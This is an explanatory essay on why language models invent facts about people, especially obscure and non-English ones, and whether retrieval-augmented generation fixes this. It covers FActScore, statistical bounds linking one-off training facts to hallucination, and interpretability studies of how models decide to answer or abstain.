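# Retrieval-augmented generation as a remedy for invented facts about people, especially the less well-known and non-English

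## The problem, the proposed remedy and what it assumes

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use language models to answer questions, and their answers often include false statements about real people. This happens most when little has been written about the person, when several people share a name, or when the sources are not in English. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is one proposed remedy. Before the model answers, other software looks the person up in a database and adds the record to the prompt, which is the text the model receives.

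For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models in May 2025 for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. Kalai, the paper's first author, is a computer scientist who is not widely known to the public. None of the models searched the web, so each answer was closed-book, meaning it came from the model alone.

| | Title | University | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
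| GPT-4o (ChatGPT) | Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning | Carnegie Mellon | 2002 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning | Harvard | 2005 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games | MIT | 2007 |
| The thesis itself | Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning | Carnegie Mellon | 2001 |

All three titles and all three years are wrong. The last row comes from the title page of Kalai's *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning* (2001).

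Suppose the prompt had also contained a short record stating that Adam Kalai received his PhD from Carnegie Mellon University in 2001, along with the title of his thesis and the name of his advisor, Avrim Blum. A working system should answer that the dissertation was *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning*, from 2001. The model needs no prior knowledge of Kalai because the answer is in the record.

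Some invented facts do far more harm than a wrong thesis title. According to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, a Norwegian user, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" ChatGPT answered with a false story that he had murdered two of his sons. The story correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town, as the digital rights group noyb reported in *AI hallucinations* (2025). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned an older version and that online search had since made the product more accurate. noyb agrees that ChatGPT stopped producing the murder story once it began to search the web for people, but warns that the false data may still be inside the model.

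### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. Kalai and colleagues call hallucinations "plausible falsehoods". *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) quotes a similar Merriam-Webster definition that also covers misleading answers. Hallucinations are hard to spot because they are plausible. Any of the three titles in the table could belong to a real machine-learning thesis, and a reader couldn't identify the fakes from the wording.

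Some false statements about people are outdated rather than invented. For example, Kalai worked at OpenAI when the paper came out and left in 2026, so a model that finished training in 2025 may still name OpenAI as Kalai's employer. Newer data would fix this error.

Sources also contain errors. The Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of doctorates, lists *Adam O. S. Kalai* with the right university, year and advisor, but with the dissertation title "Better Computers for Better People". Kalai's *Better Computers for Better People* (2001), a page on Microsoft's website, gives the same title above the abstract and report number of the real thesis. It may have been a working title, but the thesis's title page and Kalai's own 2025 reference list agree on a different one, so both entries are very probably wrong. A model that repeats their version is reproducing a mistake from its training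 text rather than inventing a fact, and Kalai and colleagues classify such cases as "garbage in, garbage out".

A model can also misread a document in its prompt. The title page of Kalai's thesis lists Avrim Blum as chair of the thesis committee and, just below, Manuel Blum as a member. If a model has this page in its prompt and names Manuel Blum as the chair, it has misread the page, and more data about Kalai would not help.

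Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) show in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that much of the confusion over the word comes from differences in what answers are checked against. Researchers on automatic summaries used "hallucination" for anything the source document did not support, even if it was true. In question answering it mostly means a statement that is false about the world. The paper's definition makes the choice explicit by specifying a reference *W*, which may be a document, a database or the world at large, and a policy *P* for which source takes precedence in a conflict. It then splits the answer into single claims and counts the answer as a hallucination if at least one claim is false under *W* and *P*. A claim that *W* cannot settle counts as unknown, not false.

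"Better Computers for Better People" is the correct answer if *W*, the source taken as true, is the genealogy database, but a hallucination if *W* is the title page. In Liu and colleagues' RAG example, retrieved documents override the model's own knowledge. Researchers call an answer faithful if it asserts only what the retrieved material supports, and under this rule a faithful answer can still be false.

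### Memory and lookup

A closed-book answer about Kalai comes from the model's memory, which is whatever training has left in its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. The literature calls this "parametric knowledge". The weights contain no page about Kalai that the model could look up. Kim (2026) points out in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that nobody can verify from outside whether a model holds a given fact. As a working test, Kim therefore counts a fact as accessible if some rewording of the question gets the model to produce it.

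RAG gives a model outside material without changing its weights. *ADAM* (Cekinmez, Ghahroodi and colleagues, 2025) presents AdamRAG, a system for biographies that works in the usual way. It finds the relevant entries in a collection, adds them to the user's question, and passes the longer prompt to the model.

The retriever searches the collection and ranks what it finds. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes an experiment in which the collection was Wikipedia, split into 100-word passages. The query was "Tell me a bio of" plus a name, and the retriever returned the five highest-ranked passages. The model was then instructed to write a biography from these passages only and warned that some might be irrelevant. For a question about Adam Kalai, a retriever would have to rank passages about him above those about Ehud Kalai, a game theorist, Gil Kalai, a mathematician,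 and Iosif Kalai, a Romanian footballer.

Many retrievers compare meaning instead of spelling by using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. Texts with similar meanings get lists that lie close together, so a question about a "dissertation" can land near a record that uses the word "thesis" instead. The common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two lists, divided by the product of their lengths as vectors. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. If the question is (3, 4) and the thesis record is (4, 3), their similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, where 1 is the maximum. If a passage about the footballer is (4, −3), its similarity to the question is (12 − 12) / 25 = 0, so the retriever ranks it lower.

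The retriever may return running text, as with Wikipedia, or a structured record, which is a database entry that lists a person's attributes in fixed fields. For example, the genealogy entry for Kalai has fields for degree, university, year, dissertation and advisor. The database behind AdamRAG has different fields. Cekinmez and colleagues keep a person only if there are entries for biography, birth date, nationality and birthplace. None of these fields is for a dissertation title, so a record could pass their test for completeness and still be no use for the question about Kalai, unless the biography happens to mention the title.

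### How researchers score a biography

A question about a thesis title has one right answer. A biography has dozens of statements, some true and some false, often within one sentence. The standard way to grade such a text is FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced in *FActScore* (2023). It breaks the text into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and reports the share of them that a chosen source supports:

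score of one biography = supported atomic facts / all atomic facts

The score of a model is the average over all the people for whom it wrote a biography.

Take an imaginary biography of Kalai, with the thesis as the source. Suppose it contains these ten atomic facts:

- Supported (seven): the thesis is from Carnegie Mellon; the field was computer science; the subject was machine learning; Avrim Blum chaired the committee; Danny Sleator was a member; a National Science Foundation fellowship helped to pay for the work; Kalai's next stop was MIT.
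- Unsupported (three): the title was *Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning*; the year was 2002; Thomas Cover was on the committee. (Cover devised an investment strategy that the thesis analyses.)

The score is 7/10, or 70%.

Every fact has the same weight in this calculation. A wrong year lowers the score as much as an invented murder conviction, and a text like the one about Holmen gets credit for the correct home town and number of children.

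The score also does not account for omissions. If the model drops the three false statements, it gets 100%. It also gets 100% if it writes only that Kalai's thesis is from Carnegie Mellon, though that is a poor biography. FActScore measures precision (how much of what the text asserts has support) but not recall (how much of what matters the text covers).

FActScore also leaves out abstentions, where a model replies that it does not know, and averages only over the people for whom the model did respond. In the tests by Min and colleagues, ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the requests and scored 58.3% on the rest. If every refusal counted as a zero, its score would be 50.0%. InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, almost never declined, so its 42.5% would barely change. Neither way of counting is obviously right, since for someone like Holmen a refusal is far better than a guess. A FActScore should therefore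 be read alongside the refusal rate.

The score also depends on the size of the source and on the grader. A fact counts as "unsupported" if the source lacks it, so a bigger source produces a higher score. In *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore* (Vu, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024), native speakers graded Spanish biographies by GPT-4, and the score was 82.9% against the person's own Wikipedia page and 86.8% against the whole Spanish Wikipedia. The grader matters even more. Human checking cost Min and colleagues about $4 per biography, so most later studies use a second model to retrieve passages and judge each fact true or false. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) compared its own automatic grader with the two original ones, and the same GPT-4 biographies scored 73.1%, 59.9% and 50.1%. All three graders ranked the ten models compared in almost the same order, so FActScore is decent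 for ranking models, but a single percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which grader produced it.

The human-graded test by Min and colleagues also leaves out nearly everyone alive, because they drew its 183 people from those who have a Wikipedia page. The much better results of recent models should be read with that in mind. Two charts in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, show rates on FActScore of 3.7% for gpt-5-thinking without web access and 1.0% with it.

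FActScore checks each fact separately. Chiang and Lee point out that a biography can therefore score 100% even if it combines facts about two people with the same name into one life, an error known as conflation.

### The argument for the remedy

Cekinmez and colleagues argue briefly that models hallucinate when information is sparse, ambiguous or not in English, so a system should look up structured facts before the model writes. The full argument needs five premises.

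1. The error comes from missing knowledge: the fact is not in the model's memory.
2. A correct record of the person exists, and the fact is in it.
3. The search finds the right person's record, whatever the language.
4. The model answers from that record.
5. Where there is no record, the model abstains.

A model that looks people up before it answers will not invent facts about them, no matter how obscure they are or what language their records are in.

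Kim gives a reason to doubt that the premise about missing knowledge always holds. If some rewording of the question gets the right title out of the model, the model had the fact in memory but failed to use it. Kim thinks that simple changes to the prompt, or to the way the model picks its words, can reduce such errors. Kim sees a likely need for outside knowledge or retraining only when no rewording works. Three wrong answers to a single question about Kalai's dissertation could come from either missing knowledge or a failure to use it.

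Kalai is a difficult case for both the record and the search. Two databases list a title that differs from the one on his thesis. The genealogy entry is under "Adam O. S. Kalai", while the 2025 paper has "Adam Tauman Kalai", so a search for the exact full name would miss the entry. Even when a record is in the prompt, the model has to use it over what it learned in training. If training has left GPT-4o with a strong association between Kalai and a thesis on boosting, the model must follow the retrieved text instead.

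For a person who has a record, the second, third and fourth premises must all hold. If each held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all three would hold in about 73% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). These figures are made up, but they illustrate why a system whose parts each work well can still get many people wrong.

The premise about abstention covers everyone else, probably most people. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Lookup does not remove this tendency to guess. Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score. Kalai and colleagues note that this remains true of a model with a search tool whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer.

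## Why models guess facts that were rarely written down

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn, and a model can't work it out from other facts about him. His doctorate from Carnegie Mellon, for example, doesn't make any day of the year more likely than another. Unless the date appeared in its training text and the model memorized it, the model can only guess among 365 days.

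Kalai and colleagues call such a fact arbitrary. In their definition, the right answer to each question is drawn at random from the possible answers, independently of the answers to other questions, so no pattern in the data can reveal it. Spelling does have patterns, so a model can learn from correct text which strings of letters look like English. Arithmetic also has rules a model can learn. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* gives the example 572 < 120523, which a model that has learned the rule can recognize as true even if nobody has ever written it down.

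Most biographies contain both predictable and arbitrary facts. Someone who finished a doctorate in 2001 was probably born in the 1960s or 1970s, so a guess at the year of birth may come close, but a guess at the exact day will almost always be wrong. The theory below is about arbitrary facts, such as the day.

### The Is-It-Valid problem

The theory is about base models, which have only been through pretraining. In this first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Later stages turn it into an assistant such as ChatGPT.

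Kalai and colleagues begin with a task that is easier than writing. The Is-It-Valid problem is to sort a set of statements into true and false. Half are true and come from ordinary text, and the other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. In the paper's illustration, "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1" is true and "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29" is false, but a reader who has never heard of either person can't tell which is which.

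Any language model can do this sorting, because it gives every statement a probability. It accepts a statement as true if the probability is above a cut-off of 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that sorts badly must also write falsehoods, unless its probabilities are off:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the error rate: the probability that a statement the model generates is false.
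- err_iiv is the share of the pile that the model sorts wrongly. The factor of 2 is there because true statements make up only half of the pile.
- |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of errors. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so for birthdays |V|/|E| is small.
- δ (delta) measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the cut-off and the share of real text that those statements make up.

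Suppose, for example, that all text consists of the birthdays of ten people, each stated equally often. There are 10 true statements and 3,640 false ones. The model has learned eight of the birthdays, gives each a probability of 1/10, and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the 730 possible statements about the other two people. Each of those gets 1/3,650, just under the cut-off of 1/3,640, so the model rejects them all. It is wrong only about the two true ones, which make up 10% of the pile. The eight statements above the cut-off have a total probability of 80%, which matches their share of real text, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 2 × 10% − 10/3,640, or 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 2/10 × 364/365, or 19.9%.

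A miscalibrated model can escape the bound by repeating only the eight birthdays it has learned, which gives it an error rate of zero. Its δ is then 20%, because it gives those eight statements all of the probability when they make up only 80% of real text. A model that picks one wrong date for each of the other two people and sticks to it also has a δ of 20%, but it errs 20% of the time. Many miscalibrated models, like this one, are no better than calibrated ones.

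Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual text. Kalai and colleagues imagine multiplying the probabilities of all statements above the cut-off by a factor *s*, then rescaling so that the total is still 1. They show that δ equals the size of the penalty's slope at *s* = 1. If δ isn't zero, a small change in *s* would lower the penalty, so further training could easily reduce it. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, fit this. The base model's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well, and the match was worse after reinforcement learning, a later stage of training.

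Putting plenty of "I don't know" into the training text doesn't help much, and the proof accounts for this case. A calibrated base model learns how often people write that they don't know a birthday, which has little to do with whether that birthday appeared in its training text.

### One-off facts and the singleton rate

To use the bound, one needs to know how many birthdays are missing from the training text, which nobody can count directly. Alan Turing found a way to estimate it, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The probability that the next observation is something new is roughly the share of observations so far that occurred exactly once. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds and 15 of them were the only one of their species, the next bird has about a 15% chance of belonging to a new species. The reasoning is that removing a single bird from the log also removes its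 species only if the bird is one of those 15.

Kalai and colleagues apply this to training text. A singleton is a question whose answer appears exactly once among the *N* training examples, leaving out examples that say "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by *N*. For arbitrary facts, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

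Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The term with *N* allows for chance variation in what the training text contains.

Suppose that the text states 1,000 people's birthdays, and 200 of them appear only once. If repeats are not counted, *N* is 1,000 and the singleton rate is 20%, so a base model should err on at least about 20% of birthdays. This is only an illustration, because with *N* = 1,000 the theorem's term for bad luck is 2.4, and the theorem guarantees no minimum error rate. A guarantee requires a much larger text. With 100 million statements, 20 million of them singletons, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% if δ is zero.

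The other reason is that *N* counts every statement, including repeats. If 200 people's birthdays appear once and 800 people's appear ten times each, there are 8,200 statements and the singleton rate is only 2.4%. The bound assumes that users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them, so most questions would be about the 800. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors when this assumption fails, as it surely does when someone asks a chatbot about neighbours and coworkers.

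In the proof, the model's errors fall on people whose birthdays never appear in the training data, and the singletons serve only to estimate how common such people are. The paper describes a calibrated model that remembers every birthday it has seen, even once, and guesses the rest. Its error rate is close to the singleton rate, so nobody can prove a much higher bound for birthdays in general. Real models also forget some of the birthdays they have seen.

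The link between one-off facts and hallucination comes from an earlier paper. Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, proved it in 2023 in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, where they call a fact that appears once a "monofact". Their typical arbitrary fact is that a certain person had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. They assume that every training document is true and contains at most one such fact, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Their simplest bound is

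hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × facts/possible hallucinations − 7/√*n*

where *n* is the number of training documents. There are vastly more false sandwich stories than true ones, so the term with 300 vanishes. For birthdays, though, it is 300/364, or 0.82, which would wipe out a monofact rate of 20%. The corresponding term in the 2025 theorem is 2/364. The later paper also added questions and "I don't know" answers, which the 2023 proof had left out.

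Kalai and Vempala argue that many facts appear only once in training text, because developers remove duplicates and because public meeting notes and similar posts are full of unremarkable facts that nobody repeats. They add that in many kinds of data, the share of items that appear only once stays about the same as the collection grows. Additional text mentions new people as well as those already in the collection.

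### Where the bound does not apply

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the argument published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) contrast birthdays with the capitals of countries. Nearly every capital appears many times in training text, so the singleton rate is about zero and the bound does not imply any errors. Models rarely get capitals wrong. At the other extreme, someone's dates of birth and death may appear only once, in a newspaper obituary.

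Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, but they are harder to explain by rarity. Authors want people to read their work, so a title tends to appear on a personal page, in a CV and in other papers' reference lists, and the singleton rate should be low. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself may be the cause, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same training text would. Kalai and Vempala had earlier suggested limited capacity as a cause, since the weights also have to hold many other kinds of information.

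Three models got the title of Kalai's dissertation wrong, but this error is less like guessing a rarely recorded birthday. The thesis has been public since 2001, so its title may have appeared several times in their training text. The statistics therefore support the premise that errors come from missing knowledge when few people wrote the fact down, but errors about more available facts may have other causes. Retrieval could help in both situations. Kalai and Vempala argue that consulting a database makes sense even if it contains nothing beyond the training text.

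The bound also does not show that assistants must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers could answer what it covers and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated as a model of ordinary text. In the *Nature* version, they write that aligned models, which later training has made into reliable assistants, "should be poorly calibrated". A separate explanation is needed for why models still guess after this training, and they propose that most tests reward guessing.

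### Experiments on facts seen once

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on training sets in which they controlled how many facts appeared only once. Their simplest models learned facts from the film database IMDb, each a list of six entries: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. These were bigram models, which choose each entry based only on the previous one. Each model trained on 10,000 lists and then generated 10,000 of its own. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated lists that were false rose in a nearly straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

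For a calibrated model, the bound would be 100% at the top end. The result doesn't contradict this, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the share of one-off facts. Some of the errors must also come from the crudeness of the bigram model rather than from missing facts. When a bigram model chooses a year, it sees only the genre, so it can attach the year of one drama to another.

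The second set of experiments is closer to the problem of inventing facts about people. Miao and Kearns generated 10,000 fictional biographies, each with a name, birth date, home town, college, major, job title and employer. They then trained four existing language models, two sizes of Google's T5 and two of OpenAI's GPT-2, on samples of these biographies. The share of one-off facts ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Again, models hallucinated less when fewer facts were one-offs, and they also learned faster.

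Miao and Kearns also deliberately miscalibrated models. With the film data, counting just 312 training examples twice, about 6% of the data, halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Counting every example twice had no effect, because the proportions stayed the same. For the smaller T5 model, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times in the last third of training, and hallucinations fell by roughly 40%. About 28% of the facts in that data appeared only once.

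The effect of timing depended on the model. Late repetition helped both T5 models but made both GPT-2 models hallucinate more. Early repetition reduced hallucination in the GPT-2 models by 8–10% and did little for T5. Repetition at both stages did not clearly help any of the four models. GPT-2 is built more like today's chatbots than T5 is, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to how well this method would work on them.

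Even where it works, the method does little for someone who asks about a particular person. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in freely generated text. They think repetition makes the model overconfident about some biographies, so it produces those more often and strays less into facts it has barely learned. That shift would not help when the user chooses the person. Miao and Kearns also measured accuracy on direct prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is". After the late repetition in T5, accuracy stayed at about its earlier level, whereas with ordinary training it kept improving slowly.

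### Popularity and accuracy in newer assistants

If rarely written facts are the problem, assistants should do worse on less popular subjects. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) tested this on three models that answered from memory. They asked each model to list everything it knew about a subject, or return an empty list if it didn't know the subject. They then compared the lists with Wikipedia and up to 20 web documents per subject to measure precision (support) and recall (coverage).

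They measured popularity by counting statements on Wikidata, a free database of structured records for the subjects of Wikipedia articles. Each group in the table had 200 subjects. The first figure is precision and the second is recall.

| Wikidata statements | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 69.0% / 34.0% | 37.4% / 35.4% | 46.4% / 9.2% |
| 20 to 49 | 64.2% / 34.0% | 42.8% / 36.8% | 43.0% / 9.2% |
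| 50 or more | 62.2% / 47.2% | 48.0% / 47.2% | 43.4% / 8.6% |

Only DeepSeek V3.2 fits the simple expectation that both figures rise with a subject's popularity. GPT-5.4 covered less about the obscure subjects, but the facts it listed about them were slightly more often supported. Llama 4 Scout covered very little about any subject, popular or obscure.

The pattern for GPT-5.4 is consistent with a model that omits facts in which it has low confidence. Assistants can do this, so the bound for base models can't directly predict such figures. A separate test by Giordano and Razniewski also suggests omission. They gave GPT-5.4 the names of 100 people, and it returned an empty list for 32 of them, twice as many as for any other kind of subject. They suspect deliberate abstention, perhaps a result of safety training, more than a lack of knowledge.

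The table is limited as evidence about obscure people. It mixes people with places, events and other subjects, and each subject needed at least ten Wikidata statements and a Wikipedia article of some length, so a private person like Arve Hjalmar Holmen would be far below the lowest group. As with FActScore, an unsupported fact may still be true. In the test on people, the texts contradicted only 5.0% of the facts from GPT-5.4, 9.9% of those from DeepSeek V3.2 and 20.8% of those from Llama 4 Scout. The texts could not settle most of the other unsupported facts.

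Dates of birth and death were among the facts that the 20 models in the main test contradicted most often. One model gave the cinematographer Robbie Ryan's birth year as 1977, while Wikipedia gives 1970. This fits the idea that dates are hard to infer from other information, although the models also made many mistakes about locations and about what kind of thing a subject was.

### What a record changes

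A record in the prompt lets the model read an arbitrary fact instead of recalling it. If the record has a field for the birth date, the model can give the right answer for every person by copying that field. It doesn't need to have seen the date in training, so the singleton rate is no longer a lower bound on its errors. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* makes a similar point about answers based on a supplied document. Models do invent things in this situation, but Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why they must, because one can check each answer against the document and discard those that don't match.

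Kalai and colleagues nevertheless state that their analysis also covers models that search and retrieve. The general inequality holds for any prompt, including one that contains a record. If a model can't tell which of two dates in its prompt belongs to the right person, it is bad at distinguishing valid answers from errors, and a calibrated model will then produce some of those errors. If the record has no birth date, the model must again guess among 365 days. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues give unlisted birthdays as an example of questions that will remain unanswerable even with web search.

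## How a model judges whether it knows a name

The singleton rate doesn't explain why an assistant invents an answer instead of saying it doesn't know. GPT-5.4 often returned an empty list when asked about people, while DeepSeek-V3 guessed at Adam Kalai's birthday.

Part of the explanation seems to lie in how models process names. A model recognises a name if its internal state distinguishes that name from names that were rare or absent in its training data. It knows a fact about the person if it can produce the fact when asked. A model can recognise the name Johannes Kepler without knowing when Kepler was born, just as a person can.

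### Features for known and unknown names

A language model turns each word or part of a word in the prompt into a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, each list has 2,304 numbers, and it is hard to tell from the numbers alone what they represent. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that breaks such a list into parts. It learns a large dictionary of patterns and rebuilds the list by adding up a few of them:

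x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here x is the model's list, each d is a pattern, each a is the amount of that pattern, and b is a constant. Training penalises large amounts as well as errors in the rebuilt list, so most amounts end up at zero. Researchers call the patterns features, and a feature is active when its amount is above zero. For example, one feature might be active only in text about basketball.

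Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that respond to whether a name is familiar. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the model complete statements about them. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

Ferrando and colleagues then gave each feature a separation score. For an "unknown" feature, this is the share of unknown entities on which it is active minus the share of known ones. A feature active on 80 of 100 unknown names and 5 of 100 known names would score 0.75. They picked the features with the highest minimum score across the four types of entity, so a feature that worked only for films would not be chosen. In Gemma 2 2B, the top "known" feature was active for Michael Jordan and LeBron James,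 while the top "unknown" feature was active for "Michael Joordan" and for Wilson Brown, a made-up basketball player.

To test whether these features affect answers, the researchers used steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature to the model's list:

new x = x + αd

With lists of just two numbers, if x is (3, 1), the feature is (0, 1) and α is 6, the new list is (3, 7). Here α is about twice the length of the vector x, roughly the strength Ferrando and colleagues used. They put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Raising the "unknown" feature brought refusals to nearly 100% for all four types of entity. When they changed the weights so that no part of the model could write to this feature, refusals fell sharply.

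Gemma normally declined to answer about Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer when the "known" feature was raised. Over the 100 questions, however, raising that feature reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in two larger models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Ferrando and colleagues found a possible mechanism in the attention heads, the parts of a model that move information from one word to another. Some heads extract a person's attributes from the name. Raising the "unknown" feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the name was famous.

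### Declining by default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Without the chat format, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". As an assistant, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

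The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks something. Features for familiar names suppress them, so the model answers "Basketball" when the question is about Michael Jordan. Anthropic calls it counter-intuitive that Claude declines by default. On this account, the model doesn't have to detect that Batkin is unknown, because it declines unless the "can't answer" features are suppressed. It invents facts when they are suppressed by mistake.

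Raising the "known answer" features for Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them for Jordan sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". However, raising the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they took their published examples from those successes.

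### Whether models normally rely on these features

Steering a feature very strongly can change a model's behaviour through pathways that the model doesn't normally use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested for this with Gemma's "unknown" feature. They repeated the steering on 400 questions about unknown entities, and refusals rose from 33% to 79%. They then edited the feature only at the last part of the entity's name. Setting it near the top of its natural range changed refusals by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Setting it to the extreme value that steering reaches raised them by 12 points.

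Changing the single feature can therefore change Gemma's behavior, but the feature probably isn't how Gemma usually decides. A broader measure of familiarity did better in Llama 3.1 8B. Che and Li based this measure on the average difference between the model's lists for known and unknown entities. Copying each unknown entity's value on it into a question about a known entity reproduced 89% of the natural gap in refusals. The reverse swap removed only 7% of the gap, perhaps because other parts of the model compensate.

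*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can hold the right information and still not act on it. The researchers asked Gemma 2 2B about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. A simple classifier told the two apart perfectly from the model's internal activations. But the direction that detected fakes had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction that produced refusals. Pushing the activations along the detection direction cut invented answers from about 70% to 40%, while pushing them along another direction that detected fakes just as well increased invented answers. Few of the questions were about people.

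Even when a push toward refusal changes the first word, the model may still go on to answer. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) got Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, to open with typical refusal wording in most cases where it had answered wrongly. It completed the refusal in only about a third of these cases and went back to answering in the rest. The unmodified model also refused for a poor reason. All 147 of its refusals concerned events after its training data ended, and nearly all those questions named a year. It refused none of the 153 questions about obscure older facts, although it got about two thirds of them wrong.

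### The commit-abstain circuit

A study from September 2026 looked at the choice between answering and abstaining more generally. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights, two each from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral 3 and Phi-4 families. Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible word a score. The researchers calculated

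margin = highest score of a word that starts an answer − highest score of a word that starts an abstention

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25, and it answered. The sign of the margin matched what the models then did in 97.6% of cases.

To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each candidate part of each model. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then added pressure to open or close them all. The parts whose gates resisted this pressure make up the circuit, typically about 5% of the model. Parts that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers than those that promote abstaining, which are often too weak to reverse the decision.

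Amplifying the abstention parts by a factor of up to three cut the average share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, and the share fell in all ten models. Before amplification, the share varied widely over the full set of questions, as Qwen 3.5 9B leaned towards answering 11% of the unanswerable ones and Gemma 3 4B 41%. Amplification also raised wrongful abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even a factor of 1,000 did not eliminate the unsupported answers.

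Training a small classifier on the circuit's activity worked better than amplifying the circuit. The classifier chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own margin did. Wrongful abstentions fell to 12.7%.

These questions were unanswerable because nobody knows the answer or because a supplied passage lacked it. The study did not cover wrong answers to answerable questions, such as when Kalai's birthday is, so it is indirect evidence about invented biographies.

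### The half-known person

Claude 3.5 Haiku's default of declining to answer protects a complete unknown from invented facts better than it protects someone whose name the model recognizes but whose details it doesn't know. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study, the model replied that it could not confidently name one.

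Some of the features that mark Michael Jordan as known were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. When the researchers suppressed them enough, the model declined to answer. Recognising Karpathy's name had apparently switched off the model's default of declining, even though the model could not name one of his papers. Something similar may have happened with Kalai, whose name appears on many papers, but nobody has traced it in the models that got the thesis title wrong.

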